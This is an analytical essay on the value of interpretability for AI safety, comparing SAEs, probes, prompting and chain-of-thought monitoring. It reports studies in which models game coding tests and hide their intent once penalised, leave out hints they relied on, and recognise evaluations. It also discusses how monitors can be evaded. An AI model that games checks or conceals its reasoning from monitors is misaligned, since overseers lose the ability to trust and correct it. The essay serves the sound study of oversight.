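The SAEs did badly on detection mostly because their labels were poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The published labels, which an AI system had written, often described particular words and missed broader ideas. The detection task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

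Prompting was much better at steering than the SAEs, even when the SAEs had better features, and the linear probe did worse than the SAEs. The average steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score barely changed.

These results clearly support Segerie in cases where the model follows instructions. A company that wants its chatbot to talk about baseball should prompt it to. But prompting works because developers train models to follow instructions, and safety researchers worry about models that only appear to follow them. AxBench has no tasks like Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, where telling Claude that it wasn't in a test would have helped little.

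### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the SAEs but replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in each post, found the tag that best matched this pattern, and kept only the features with the closest matches. Then they steered the 9-billion-parameter model with those features.

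On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Steering with 100 random features under the old labels gave results about as poor as those in AxBench. With the new method, features that became active in posts about a topic mostly made the model write about that topic too, which is an encouraging sign about what features are. Wu and colleagues had found that features chosen for detection steered no better than the others.

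The comparison still favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising features, whereas AxBench sampled widely, and the LoRA score they tried to match was measured on AxBench's concepts, not their own. The new topics may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen say they tuned the steering strength for each feature while AxBench used one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept in AxBench.

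SAE steering remained worse than prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal". They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product, but they think researchers can use it to check whether a feature's label is right.

Their method also gives up some of what made SAEs attractive, because SAEs were supposed to find concepts without labelled data and the method needs a large labelled dataset to use one well. Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, teases SAE researchers about this in *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song he wrote in June 2026 in response to the paper. He says supervision gets in anyway, because researchers keep adjusting an SAE until it finds what they expected.

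### What a concept costs

Potts also objects to the price of SAEs. He estimates that the computing power to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost $210,000 to $350,000. This leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and of storing about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations. In AxBench, each labelled example cost less than $0.00006, and each concept needed 144 of them:

- 144 examples × $0.00006 = about $0.009 for one concept
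- $0.00864 (the unrounded figure) × 500 concepts = about $4 for the whole benchmark
- $210,000 to $350,000 ÷ 30 million features, roughly the number in Gemma Scope = about $0.007 to $0.012 for one feature

So an SAE feature costs about as much as a set of labelled examples, but you have to buy 30 million features at once. Someone who already knows which 500 concepts she wants should pay the $4, plus a little for training. The SAEs may be the better choice for someone who doesn't know what she is looking for, particularly if another organisation has already paid for them.

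Potts doubts that SAEs are worthwhile even in this second case. Nobody has shown that they reliably find a model's most important concepts. If an expected concept is missing, the SAE may have failed to find it or the model may not have it, and checking requires changing and retraining the SAE. Many of Gemma Scope's 30 million features also probably overlap, since it contains hundreds of SAEs for the same few models.

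### Is a probe interpretability?

If probes count as interpretability, DeepMind's experiment showed one interpretability method outperforming another, and researchers should simply use more probes. If probes don't count, the experiment showed ordinary machine learning outperforming interpretability, as Segerie would have predicted.

Wu and colleagues describe training probes as a popular interpretability method. A probe reads a model's internals, and researchers can study its direction or use it to steer the model. Jørgensen and Hansen see even less of a boundary between probes and interpretability, because they treat an SAE as a large set of probes not yet labelled.

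Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability when it is used only as a classifier. Someone who trains a probe to flag harmful requests, and looks only at its answers, has learned nothing about how the model works. The activations just serve as a convenient numerical description of the text. In his view such a probe is an alternative to interpretability, and when it works better, people should conclude that they need interpretability less than they thought. He would count the probe if the researcher used the direction it found in some way.

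A successful probe is a counterexample to Segerie's claim, because the alternatives he had in mind, such as prompting, don't need a model's activations. But much of his post argues that people don't need to understand models to make them safer, and a probe is a good example of that. He was also unsure in 2023 whether steering counted as interpretability.

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which the developer has and most outsiders don't, but very little understanding of what they mean. The comparisons so far support giving safety teams access to internals much more than they support spending years on explaining them.

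They don't rule that out either, because most of them tested SAEs. Potts recalls that from May 2024 to March 2025 people often treated SAEs as all of interpretability, then suddenly abandoned them. He compares this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting irregular curves.

### Probes in production

Casper argued in 2023, and Segerie repeated, that no interpretability technique was publicly known to have been used in production in a leading model such as ChatGPT. Segerie contrasted this with the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter turned each picture into a list of numbers, compared it with the lists for some banned concepts, and blocked the picture if any were too similar. Segerie called this method vulgar, but it was at least in use, and it works much like a probe.

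If probes count, Casper's statement is now out of date. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, reports that its findings informed the misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. The research focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes often failed when inputs went from short to long. This can happen when a probe averages its readings over a long document, which may dilute a single malicious passage until the probe misses it. The team designed probes that handled long inputs better, and got the best accuracy for the money by combining a probe with a language model prompted to judge the text.

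Anthropic described a similar system that month in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and measured it on real traffic. Its earlier filter used separate AI models to read what users and Claude wrote, which added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Claude. The new system screens every exchange with a probe on Claude's activations and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. Anthropic reported that the new system adds about 1%.

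For every $1 million of computing power that Claude uses, the filter would cost about $10,000 instead of $237,000. The probe is almost free because it uses activations Claude has already computed, while a separate classifier has to process the whole text again. Some of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier on fewer exchanges, and a cheap filter without access to Claude's internals could do that too.

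SAEs have a weaker record in products. Goodfire has said that the Japanese company Rakuten uses classifiers built on SAE features to find personal information in messages, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and was describing its own product.

The probes at Google and Anthropic undermine Segerie's view that methods without access to a model's internals would do better, at least for detecting misuse. Both companies got good results by combining the two kinds of method rather than choosing between them. But these probes detect misuse by people, and a company can write or generate as many examples of that as it needs, whereas developers lack good examples of a model deceiving them.

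### When nobody has the right examples

Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when developers lack such examples. Suppose a company wants a model to give the answer the model believes, but worries that it will give the answer its human rater believes. These two kinds of model give different answers only when the rater is wrong, and then she will mark the honest answer as a mistake. Ordinary training on her marks would reward the wrong model, and a probe trained on them could learn the wrong distinction. If researchers could find the mechanisms inside the model that produce each kind of answer, they could keep the honest one and remove the other without better labels.

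A commenter asked Marks whether this would happen in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and a company that put the same work into creating data might get the examples it needed. To separate honesty from agreement, for instance, it could use questions that experts can answer but the raters usually get wrong. This seems a good reply for current models, but it gets weaker as models start to answer questions that no expert can check.

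Marks's own demonstration, the classifier that guessed jobs partly from gender, turned out to be too easy a test. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, including Marks and Nanda, tried a harder one. They wanted to stop models trained on insecure code from becoming malicious in general, as OpenAI's models had, without adding examples of good behaviour. They found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, and blocked them during training. The model still learned the coding task, but it gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers.

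This is good evidence that using a model's internals can make up for missing examples. It doesn't show that the internals were necessary, and a method that didn't use them soon appeared. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training data that asked for the bad behaviour. For example, a model that sees such an instruction with every piece of insecure code can learn to write insecure code on request without becoming malicious in general. When they removed the instruction after training, the model misbehaved much less than one trained without it. The method didn't need examples of good behaviour either.

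The two teams ran different experiments, so their figures don't show which method works better. Both methods also rely on a person to recognise the unwanted trait, either by spotting it in a list of directions or by knowing about it in advance. Neither team tested the case Marks cares about most, where the person giving the labels can't tell which answer is right.

### Norms, regulation and trust between rivals

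Several entries on Nanda's longlist concern governance, including norms for developers, regulation and trust between rivals. Segerie answered the one on norms with "Evals, evals, evals", meaning behavioural evaluations, and applied the same answer to regulation.

In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Hubinger agreed that evaluations might become the main tool of AI governance, but said that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. If so, the success of evaluations would make interpretability more important rather than less.

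They may both be right, but about different evaluations. Testers can find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon by asking it to, and their main worry is whether they have tried hard enough. To find out whether a model will behave well after release, they also have to know whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports Hubinger on this point, because steering exposed modestly more misbehaviour than the ordinary tests had, though the rest of the evaluation was largely behavioural.

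So far, lawmakers have mostly followed Segerie's approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the methods. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice. The code's examples of suitable evaluations include question sets, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and model organisms. Interpretability isn't among the examples, but the code allows other methods.

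In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also defined most danger thresholds by what a model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, and they check this mainly by testing the model. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also covered models that might undermine human control, but its first suggested safeguard was to monitor their written reasoning. Anthropic voluntarily uses interpretability in some of its audits. Amodei has proposed that governments require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would encourage interpretability work without making a model's release depend on tools that may not be reliable.

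The theory about trust between rivals has the least support. A company would have to let a competitor examine its model's activations, and it would be reluctant to expose one of its most valuable secrets in that way. Outsiders can run behavioural tests without access to the activations. A neutral inspector could solve the secrecy problem but, whichever method she used, would still need some way to confirm that the company was using the model it had submitted.

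Segerie's comparison with the public statement on AI risk isn't very fair. Signing a statement shows that people share a concern, but it doesn't let one company check what another is building. Rivals who agreed to slow down would need such checks, and behavioural tests might not be enough, because a model that had learned to recognise the tests could pass them.

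## Is a model's written reasoning easier to monitor than its internals?

Segerie's preferred substitute for interpretability was reading what the model writes. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argued that the first AI as capable as a person would have to put some of its reasoning into words to devise an effective plan against humanity. He thought monitoring those words would be "way easier" than probing the model's internals, so he wanted developers and regulators to keep models reasoning in English that people can follow. An overseer who reads the plan can also step in before the model acts on it, whereas a behavioural test detects a problem only once the model misbehaves.

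### Why a dangerous plan might need words

Segerie took this argument from Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. A language model writes one token at a time, running once through its layers for each token (a forward pass). Each layer can build on the one before it, so a model with 80 layers gets about 80 consecutive steps per token, however much it computes in parallel. Writing gives it more steps because later passes can build on the text it has already written. Roger supposes that one token in ten records something useful. On that assumption, an 80-layer model that writes 4,000 tokens would get 400 times as many consecutive steps, or about 32,000.

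Roger expected that models with many more than 2,000 layers would be too expensive to train before 2030, and he doubted that 2,000 steps were enough to work out how to defeat humanity. He compared this with a person thinking for two minutes, who goes through more than 100,000 steps because a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire.

His argument needs three hypotheses to be true:

- The first systems that can automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
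- Those models can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
- They will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger gave a 20% chance that all three hypotheses were true, assuming such systems arrive before 2030. Segerie thought it was "more like 60%" and didn't repeat the condition. If the hypotheses were independent and equally likely, Roger's figure would imply a 58% chance for each and Segerie's an 84% chance, so they may disagree less about each hypothesis than about all three together.

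Roger also explains how he could be wrong. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might be powerful enough that models develop a private language or do without written notes. New model designs might fit many more steps into one forward pass. And an AI that was extraordinarily good at hacking might not need an elaborate plan.

Even Segerie's 60% doesn't estimate how likely monitoring is to work. Roger chose the word "translucent" because he counts text as English even if training has filled it with information humans can't read. He wrote that AI systems with translucent thoughts "are not safe by default". Monitoring would work only if the text also meant what it appears to mean and someone or something read it carefully enough.

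### Small models that talk to each other

Segerie had two proposals for making a model's written reasoning more trustworthy. One was process-based training, which rewards a model for each explicit step of its reasoning instead of just the final result. He hoped this would get models used to spelling out their thoughts and make it harder for them to skip steps. It might not reduce their performance, since training on steps had already made models better at mathematics.

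The other proposal was cognitive emulation. Instead of building one model as capable as GPT-4, developers would connect several models about as capable as GPT-3. These would send each other messages in plain English before the system produced its output. A deceptive plan that took several models to work out would have to appear in the messages. Interpretability would be necessary only if one of the individual models was deceptive.

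Roger sketches how people might supervise such a system. One model reads the task, divides it up and passes the parts to other models, which may divide them again. An oversight system summarises the messages between models and flags unusual ones for people. If the models come up with a new concept, the whole system pauses until the overseers understand it. For critical tasks, several independent teams read each message before the next model receives it.

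The oversight system would have to catch nearly every deceptive plan. In Roger's example, a system writes one such plan an hour for ten years, or about 88,000 plans. He puts the chance that at least one gets through at 8%, which implies that the monitor misses about one plan in a million. He then supposes that developers use each plan they catch to improve the models, making the wait for the next plan 1% longer each time. Only several hundred plans would then appear in ten years, and the chance that one gets through falls to about 0.06%. Most of the safety in this example therefore comes from training on the plans that are caught.

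Segerie doubted that anyone would build a cognitive emulation. He expected it to be "an engineering nightmare", less robust than a single large model and more expensive for the same ability. Roger gave a 5% chance that the first such AI systems would use a related design, in which separate, limited models each do one bounded task. One commenter on *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* put the figure at 90% or more for systems that compete with human professionals, arguing that engineers can't debug anything looser. To check for hidden content, he suggested having a different model continue the task from the same written notes. If it does much worse, the notes may have contained something that only the first model could read.

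### Hubinger's two objections

Hubinger doubted that a model would write its deception down legibly. He raised a second objection in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*: if a monitor did find deceptive reasoning and developers trained the model not to write it, why wouldn't the model just get better at hiding it?

The second objection is a problem for Roger's calculation, which assumes that each caught plan makes later ones rarer. If the training instead makes later plans harder to see, the miss rate rises and the benefit may disappear.

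The same objection applies to Hubinger's own remedy, using interpretability to select for good thinking, as Segerie had pointed out. Developers can use either kind of monitor without training against it, but then their only safe responses to a warning are to stop, or to look for the cause and change something else.

In 2023 this debate was mostly about a prompting technique, because models reasoned in writing mainly when users asked them to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. This supported Segerie's prediction that models would reason in English, but it also involved the kind of training that Roger had worried about.

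### Do models mention the hints they use?

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour. Tests of written reasoning, which Segerie proposes monitoring as an alternative to interpretability, have therefore mostly not used interpretability.

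Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. Others involved misconduct, such as a message giving an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

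When the models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, the figures were 20% and 29%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

The team also trained models in six artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to give that answer on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

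*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for the same problem without planting anything. It gave models pairs of questions that couldn't both have the answer "yes", such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Models sometimes said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Reasoning models seem to be more faithful in general, although *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that one of the studies supporting this used only hints in which the user suggests an answer.

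### Catching a model that cheats

A monitor can use written reasoning that isn't faithful in every respect. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. A model might misdescribe how it adds two numbers but still reveal in writing that it plans to cheat. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out important factors.

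In its 2025 study *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger reasoning model that was being trained on programming tasks. The reasoning model sometimes passed the tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. Even GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker programmer, caught a fair amount. Monitoring the model during training let the team find and fix flaws in the tasks as the model exploited them.

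This was the kind of practical success that Casper had asked of interpretability. It also helps with a problem Segerie thought interpretability would struggle with, because a weak model that can read English may be able to oversee a much stronger one.

The two companies' results seem to conflict because the models were doing different things. Using a hint takes almost no thought. A model that reads that a professor favours answer A can choose A in a single forward pass and then write any justification. Cheating on a programming task may take several steps, since the model has to find a weakness in the tests, decide how to exploit it and write the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took work to decode, and found that the models almost always wrote out that work. Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion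 the same year in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

Roger had expected models to skip steps or invent justifications on easy tasks. He thought this didn't matter much, provided that they couldn't do the most dangerous planning without writing. The results with hints are therefore weak evidence against his hypotheses, but stronger evidence against the broader hope that overseers can learn why a model did something just by reading its explanation. That matters for harms that need little planning, such as flattering a user or slipping a small flaw into code.

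OpenAI's researchers also tried penalising the model when the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With a strong enough penalty, the model kept cheating but often stopped revealing it in the text. This supports Hubinger's second objection. OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, even if that means accepting some unwanted behaviour to keep it visible.

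The result also creates a conflict between Segerie's proposals. Process-based training deliberately optimizes the written steps. This may produce reasoning that looks more careful and complete, but in learning what good steps look like, the model also learns what its overseers want to read. Keeping reasoning legible, as Segerie hopes to do, may therefore require using less of the training he recommended for that purpose.

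### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They gave two reasons why monitoring might work. The first, much as Roger had argued, is that a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. The second is that current models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even when they don't have to. The second reason is much less dependable, because a change in training could remove that tendency without making the model less capable.

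The paper describes several ways developers could lose this opportunity. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not encourage readable reasoning. Training that makes a model's final answers look better may also affect its reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning directly. Companies might also switch to models that reason without text. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

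OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* attempted such measurements, with fairly encouraging results. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability by much. Asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies improved monitorability further.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power a "monitorability tax". The finding somewhat supports the idea behind cognitive emulation, which Segerie later summarised as using the least powerful model capable of the task and getting more out of it through the system around it. Developers can apply the idea without building a network of small models. They would still have to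 pay for the extra computing power, and a company in a hurry may prefer the larger model's quicker answers.

The encouraging result about reinforcement learning applied only to models of that time. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, reports reduced monitorability. This is the most important evidence against Segerie's alternative so far, because monitoring matters most for the most capable models. It doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything, since a more capable model may need fewer written steps for a given task, just as an experienced accountant can skip working that a student has to write down. Training may also have made the model's notes terser or changed what they include. More thinking time might help in the first case, but if training is the cause, developers may have to change how they train the model.

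A larger loss would come from latent reasoning, in which a model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains that developers might want this because English needs filler words such as "the" and "is", each of which takes computing power, and because some useful thoughts may not fit into words. In his later review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie warned about a design of this kind from Meta and urged developers to choose models that reason in tokens. If companies ignore that advice, the faithfulness of chains of thought will no longer matter, because there won't be any to read.

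*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that models start from mostly benign patterns of human reasoning, and that training would have to reward particular kinds of bad behaviour to turn them into schemers. It adds that some of these reasons would still hold if readable reasoning stopped playing an important role, at least for the first systems somewhat better than people. This makes the loss of readable reasoning less alarming, but it would still remove one way to check whether a particular model is benign.

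### Does this make internals more important?

Segerie was right that reading a model's reasoning would soon be useful. By 2025, people were using it to catch misbehaviour in a frontier model during training, without any theory of features or circuits. That is good reason to think interpretability was redundant for complicated misbehaviour by that year's models.

Reading the chain of thought was a less durable alternative than he hoped, which raises the value of studying internals. In the formula for his objections, interpretability's value is its chance of success times its benefit over the best alternative, minus its harm. With invented scores of 100 for interpretability, 90 for reading the chain of thought and 5 for harm, a 50% chance of success gives a value of 0. If the score for reading the chain of thought falls to 60, the value rises to 15. But if interpretability has only a 5% chance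 of success, the same fall raises its value only from −4.5 to −3, because a worse alternative doesn't make interpretability more likely to succeed.

An easier response is to keep written reasoning monitorable. Developers can avoid training on chains of thought, pay for longer reasoning and refuse to switch to models that reason in latent space. Nobody has a comparable way to make the internals of an existing model readable. As long as companies are willing to take these steps, reduced monitorability supports Segerie's advice at least as much as it supports more interpretability research.

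Internals are more clearly useful when the written reasoning is uninformative, which can happen even if developers make no mistakes. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has still processed the hint, so its activations may contain evidence that its explanation leaves out. A probe trained on suitable examples could look for that evidence. The probe may also miss different things from a monitor that reads the text, which is Nanda's reason for combining methods.

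If companies adopt latent reasoning, overseers will be able to monitor only the model's behaviour and its internals. Researchers would need interpretability more than they do now, but it might also be harder. The model could carry out thousands of steps without writing anything, so researchers would have no text to compare with its activations when trying to work out what those steps meant.

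## Does interpretability reveal anything that behaviour does not?

Researchers also want to learn things nobody knows yet by studying models' internals, and Nanda's longlist includes two versions of this idea. One is that understanding today's models could let people predict what future models will do. The other is microscope AI, in which people examine a model to learn what it knows and never deploy it as an agent. Segerie thought people would learn more in both cases by watching what models do.

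### Which came first?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie claims that interpretability mostly explains phenomena after someone has found them another way, and asks whether there are any counterexamples. He points out that DALL-E 2, an image generator, couldn't spell the words in its pictures, and that a rival, Imagen, could two months later. Nobody had used interpretability to study the problem. He thinks anyone curious about future systems would do better to read new conference papers or look at AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model work through tasks by itself.

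One of his examples, the induction head, is a better case for interpretability than he allows. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and later repeats the word "Captain". An attention head in an earlier layer has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" is marked "Captain". The induction head attends to a word with that mark and makes the model more likely to write "Okafor" next. Because it relies on the earlier head's output, a model of the usual design needs at least two layers to do this.

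Segerie is right that a copying test reveals the ability without any knowledge of the mechanism. But Anthropic's researchers had already described the mechanism in tiny models in 2021, and their 2022 study linked it to a sudden improvement early in the training of larger models. Knowing the mechanism gave them a reason to test copying. It also implied that a one-layer model wouldn't improve suddenly unless someone changed its design so that one layer could do both steps. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this prediction, and the results matched. This is a limited counterexample to Segerie's claim, because the models were small and the same team proposed the idea and tested it.

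His other example, grokking, fits the claim better. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that small networks trained on arithmetic first memorised their examples and then, much later, suddenly began to get new ones right. Interpretability researchers started studying the effect only after that report.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition on a "clock" with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, you can add 9 and 5 by adding angles. Nine o'clock is 270° and five o'clock is 150°, which makes 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The network does something similar. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

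**cos(w × (a + b − c))**

where *w* is a whole number times 360°/113. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, and the network adds the scores for several values of *w* to make the right answer stand out.

Once the team knew this, they could measure how far the network had developed the clock method at each point in training. The method had developed gradually over thousands of passes through the data, while the network still did badly on new sums. Performance jumped only when training removed what the network had memorised. In the longlist, Nanda had hoped for this kind of early warning of sudden changes. But to calculate these measures, the team needed to know which values of *w* the finished network used, and those vary between training runs, so nobody training that network for the first time could have used the measures to predict the jump.

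### Sudden skills and smooth curves

In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a more general theory, the quantization model of neural scaling, to explain why language models' average error falls smoothly as they get bigger even though some of their abilities appear abruptly. They suggest that a model learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with the ones it needs most often, and that the average error falls smoothly because there are so many skills. If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the error left after the model has learned *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. With α = 1, for example, a model that learns ten times as many skills has about a tenth as much error left.

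The team tested this on artificial tasks, and also grouped a small language model's predictions by how each one would change the model's weights. Some groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. But researchers already knew about the smooth curves and sudden abilities that the theory explained. The theory doesn't tell you where a dangerous skill comes in the order, or whether it is one skill or a combination of many, and you would need to know both to forecast when models will learn it.

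### A prediction about training data

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples becomes malicious in general, from behaviour alone, by asking models questions. They reported it in February 2025, and OpenAI's work on persona features explained part of the cause that June.

The explanation then became useful for prediction. OpenAI reported that its "toxic persona" feature was already more active in some models trained on data that was only 5% bad, even though its behavioural test did not yet show those models to be misaligned. In August, Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried in *Persona Vectors* to predict how training would change a model before they trained it.

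"Persona Vectors" identifies directions in a model's activations for three traits: malice, flattery and making things up. Its method compares the activations for the answers in a set of training examples with the activations for the answers the model would have given by itself. If the training answers lie further along the flattery direction, the method predicts that training on them will make the model flatter more. Predictions made this way before training were mostly accurate. The method also picked out harmful examples that an AI judge had missed when it read the text.

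This is the best answer to Segerie's request for a counterexample, because researchers used a model's internals to predict behaviour before it appeared. It is still far from predicting how future systems will behave. Both models were small, and the researchers had to name the traits in advance. A company could also train a cheap copy on some of the data and see how it behaves, but this method has the advantage that it can identify the examples responsible.

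In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park gives a reason to doubt that predictions will ever reach much further. He distinguishes systems whose future you can calculate by a shortcut from systems that you have to run step by step. Astronomers can work out where the earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between, but ecosystems often allow no such shortcut. If neural networks are like ecosystems, then even with a perfect description of a network, you would have to run it to find out what it will do.

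Park's argument has more force against exact predictions than rough ones. *Persona Vectors* predicted only that a trait would become stronger, not any particular answer, and a simple calculation was enough for that. A rough prediction may be all the warning developers need for safety, but it could be useless if an AI behaves well until a rare opportunity comes up.

### The microscope dilemma

Segerie describes microscope AI as running a model halfway, so that people can read its activations without it ever acting. He objects that a search will find whatever is already written down, while finding anything new usually takes an agent. He adds that people are poor at learning from a model's internals. He doesn't expect anyone to learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao. Go players learned new strategies from AI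 programs by watching them play.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged during the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Segerie objected that the study had probed only for concepts that an existing chess program, Stockfish, already used. Such a search can show when AlphaZero learned what people know, but it can't teach people anything new about chess. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he called this "a pretty bad start". Bushnaq agreed that AlphaZero was using methods nobody had identified, but blamed researchers for looking only for things they would recognise.

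### What four grandmasters learned

About a month after that debate, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reported a way to find concepts without a list of known ones. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The team looked for directions in its activations that separated the continuations it preferred from worse ones. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

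They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

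The last column assumes 12 puzzles in each test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which fits both the percentages and the totals. On that assumption, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but nearly half the gain came from one player, and the fourth player's result could easily be luck. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would have made a useful comparison.

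A peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the results as machine-guided discovery and teaching at the highest human level. Most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero and hasn't released it, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on AlphaZero itself. They could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, a public program that learned in a similar way.

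Segerie was impressed by the AlphaZero study, but thought it was more like a very detailed analysis of behaviour, guided by the model's internals. That description fits the lessons, because the grandmasters studied chess moves selected using the internals and never had to understand an activation. A worthwhile follow-up would test whether a good coach could have chosen equally useful positions just by looking for AlphaZero's most surprising moves.

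He also pointed out that AlphaZero is an agent and not a pure microscope. This is true, but his dilemma is less serious in this case because AlphaZero did the experiments it needed to discover anything new on a simulated chessboard, where it couldn't harm anyone. Microscope AI was supposed to avoid releasing powerful agents into the world, and an agent confined to a board game doesn't defeat that purpose. The dilemma is much stronger for subjects such as medicine or politics, where no simulator is good enough and a model would have to experiment in the real world.

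Better models may also be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". If that is right, these representations may contain a lot for people to discover, and it may be very hard to understand. A more mundane explanation is that the deeper layers are used to choose a move, which no longer requires a clear record of the position.

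### A sign of Alzheimer's disease

Amodei hopes that interpretability will also help science, because models trained on DNA and protein data find patterns that people struggle to understand. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for biology, reported a result of this kind. Researchers examined a Prima Mente model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but the companies presented them as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's.

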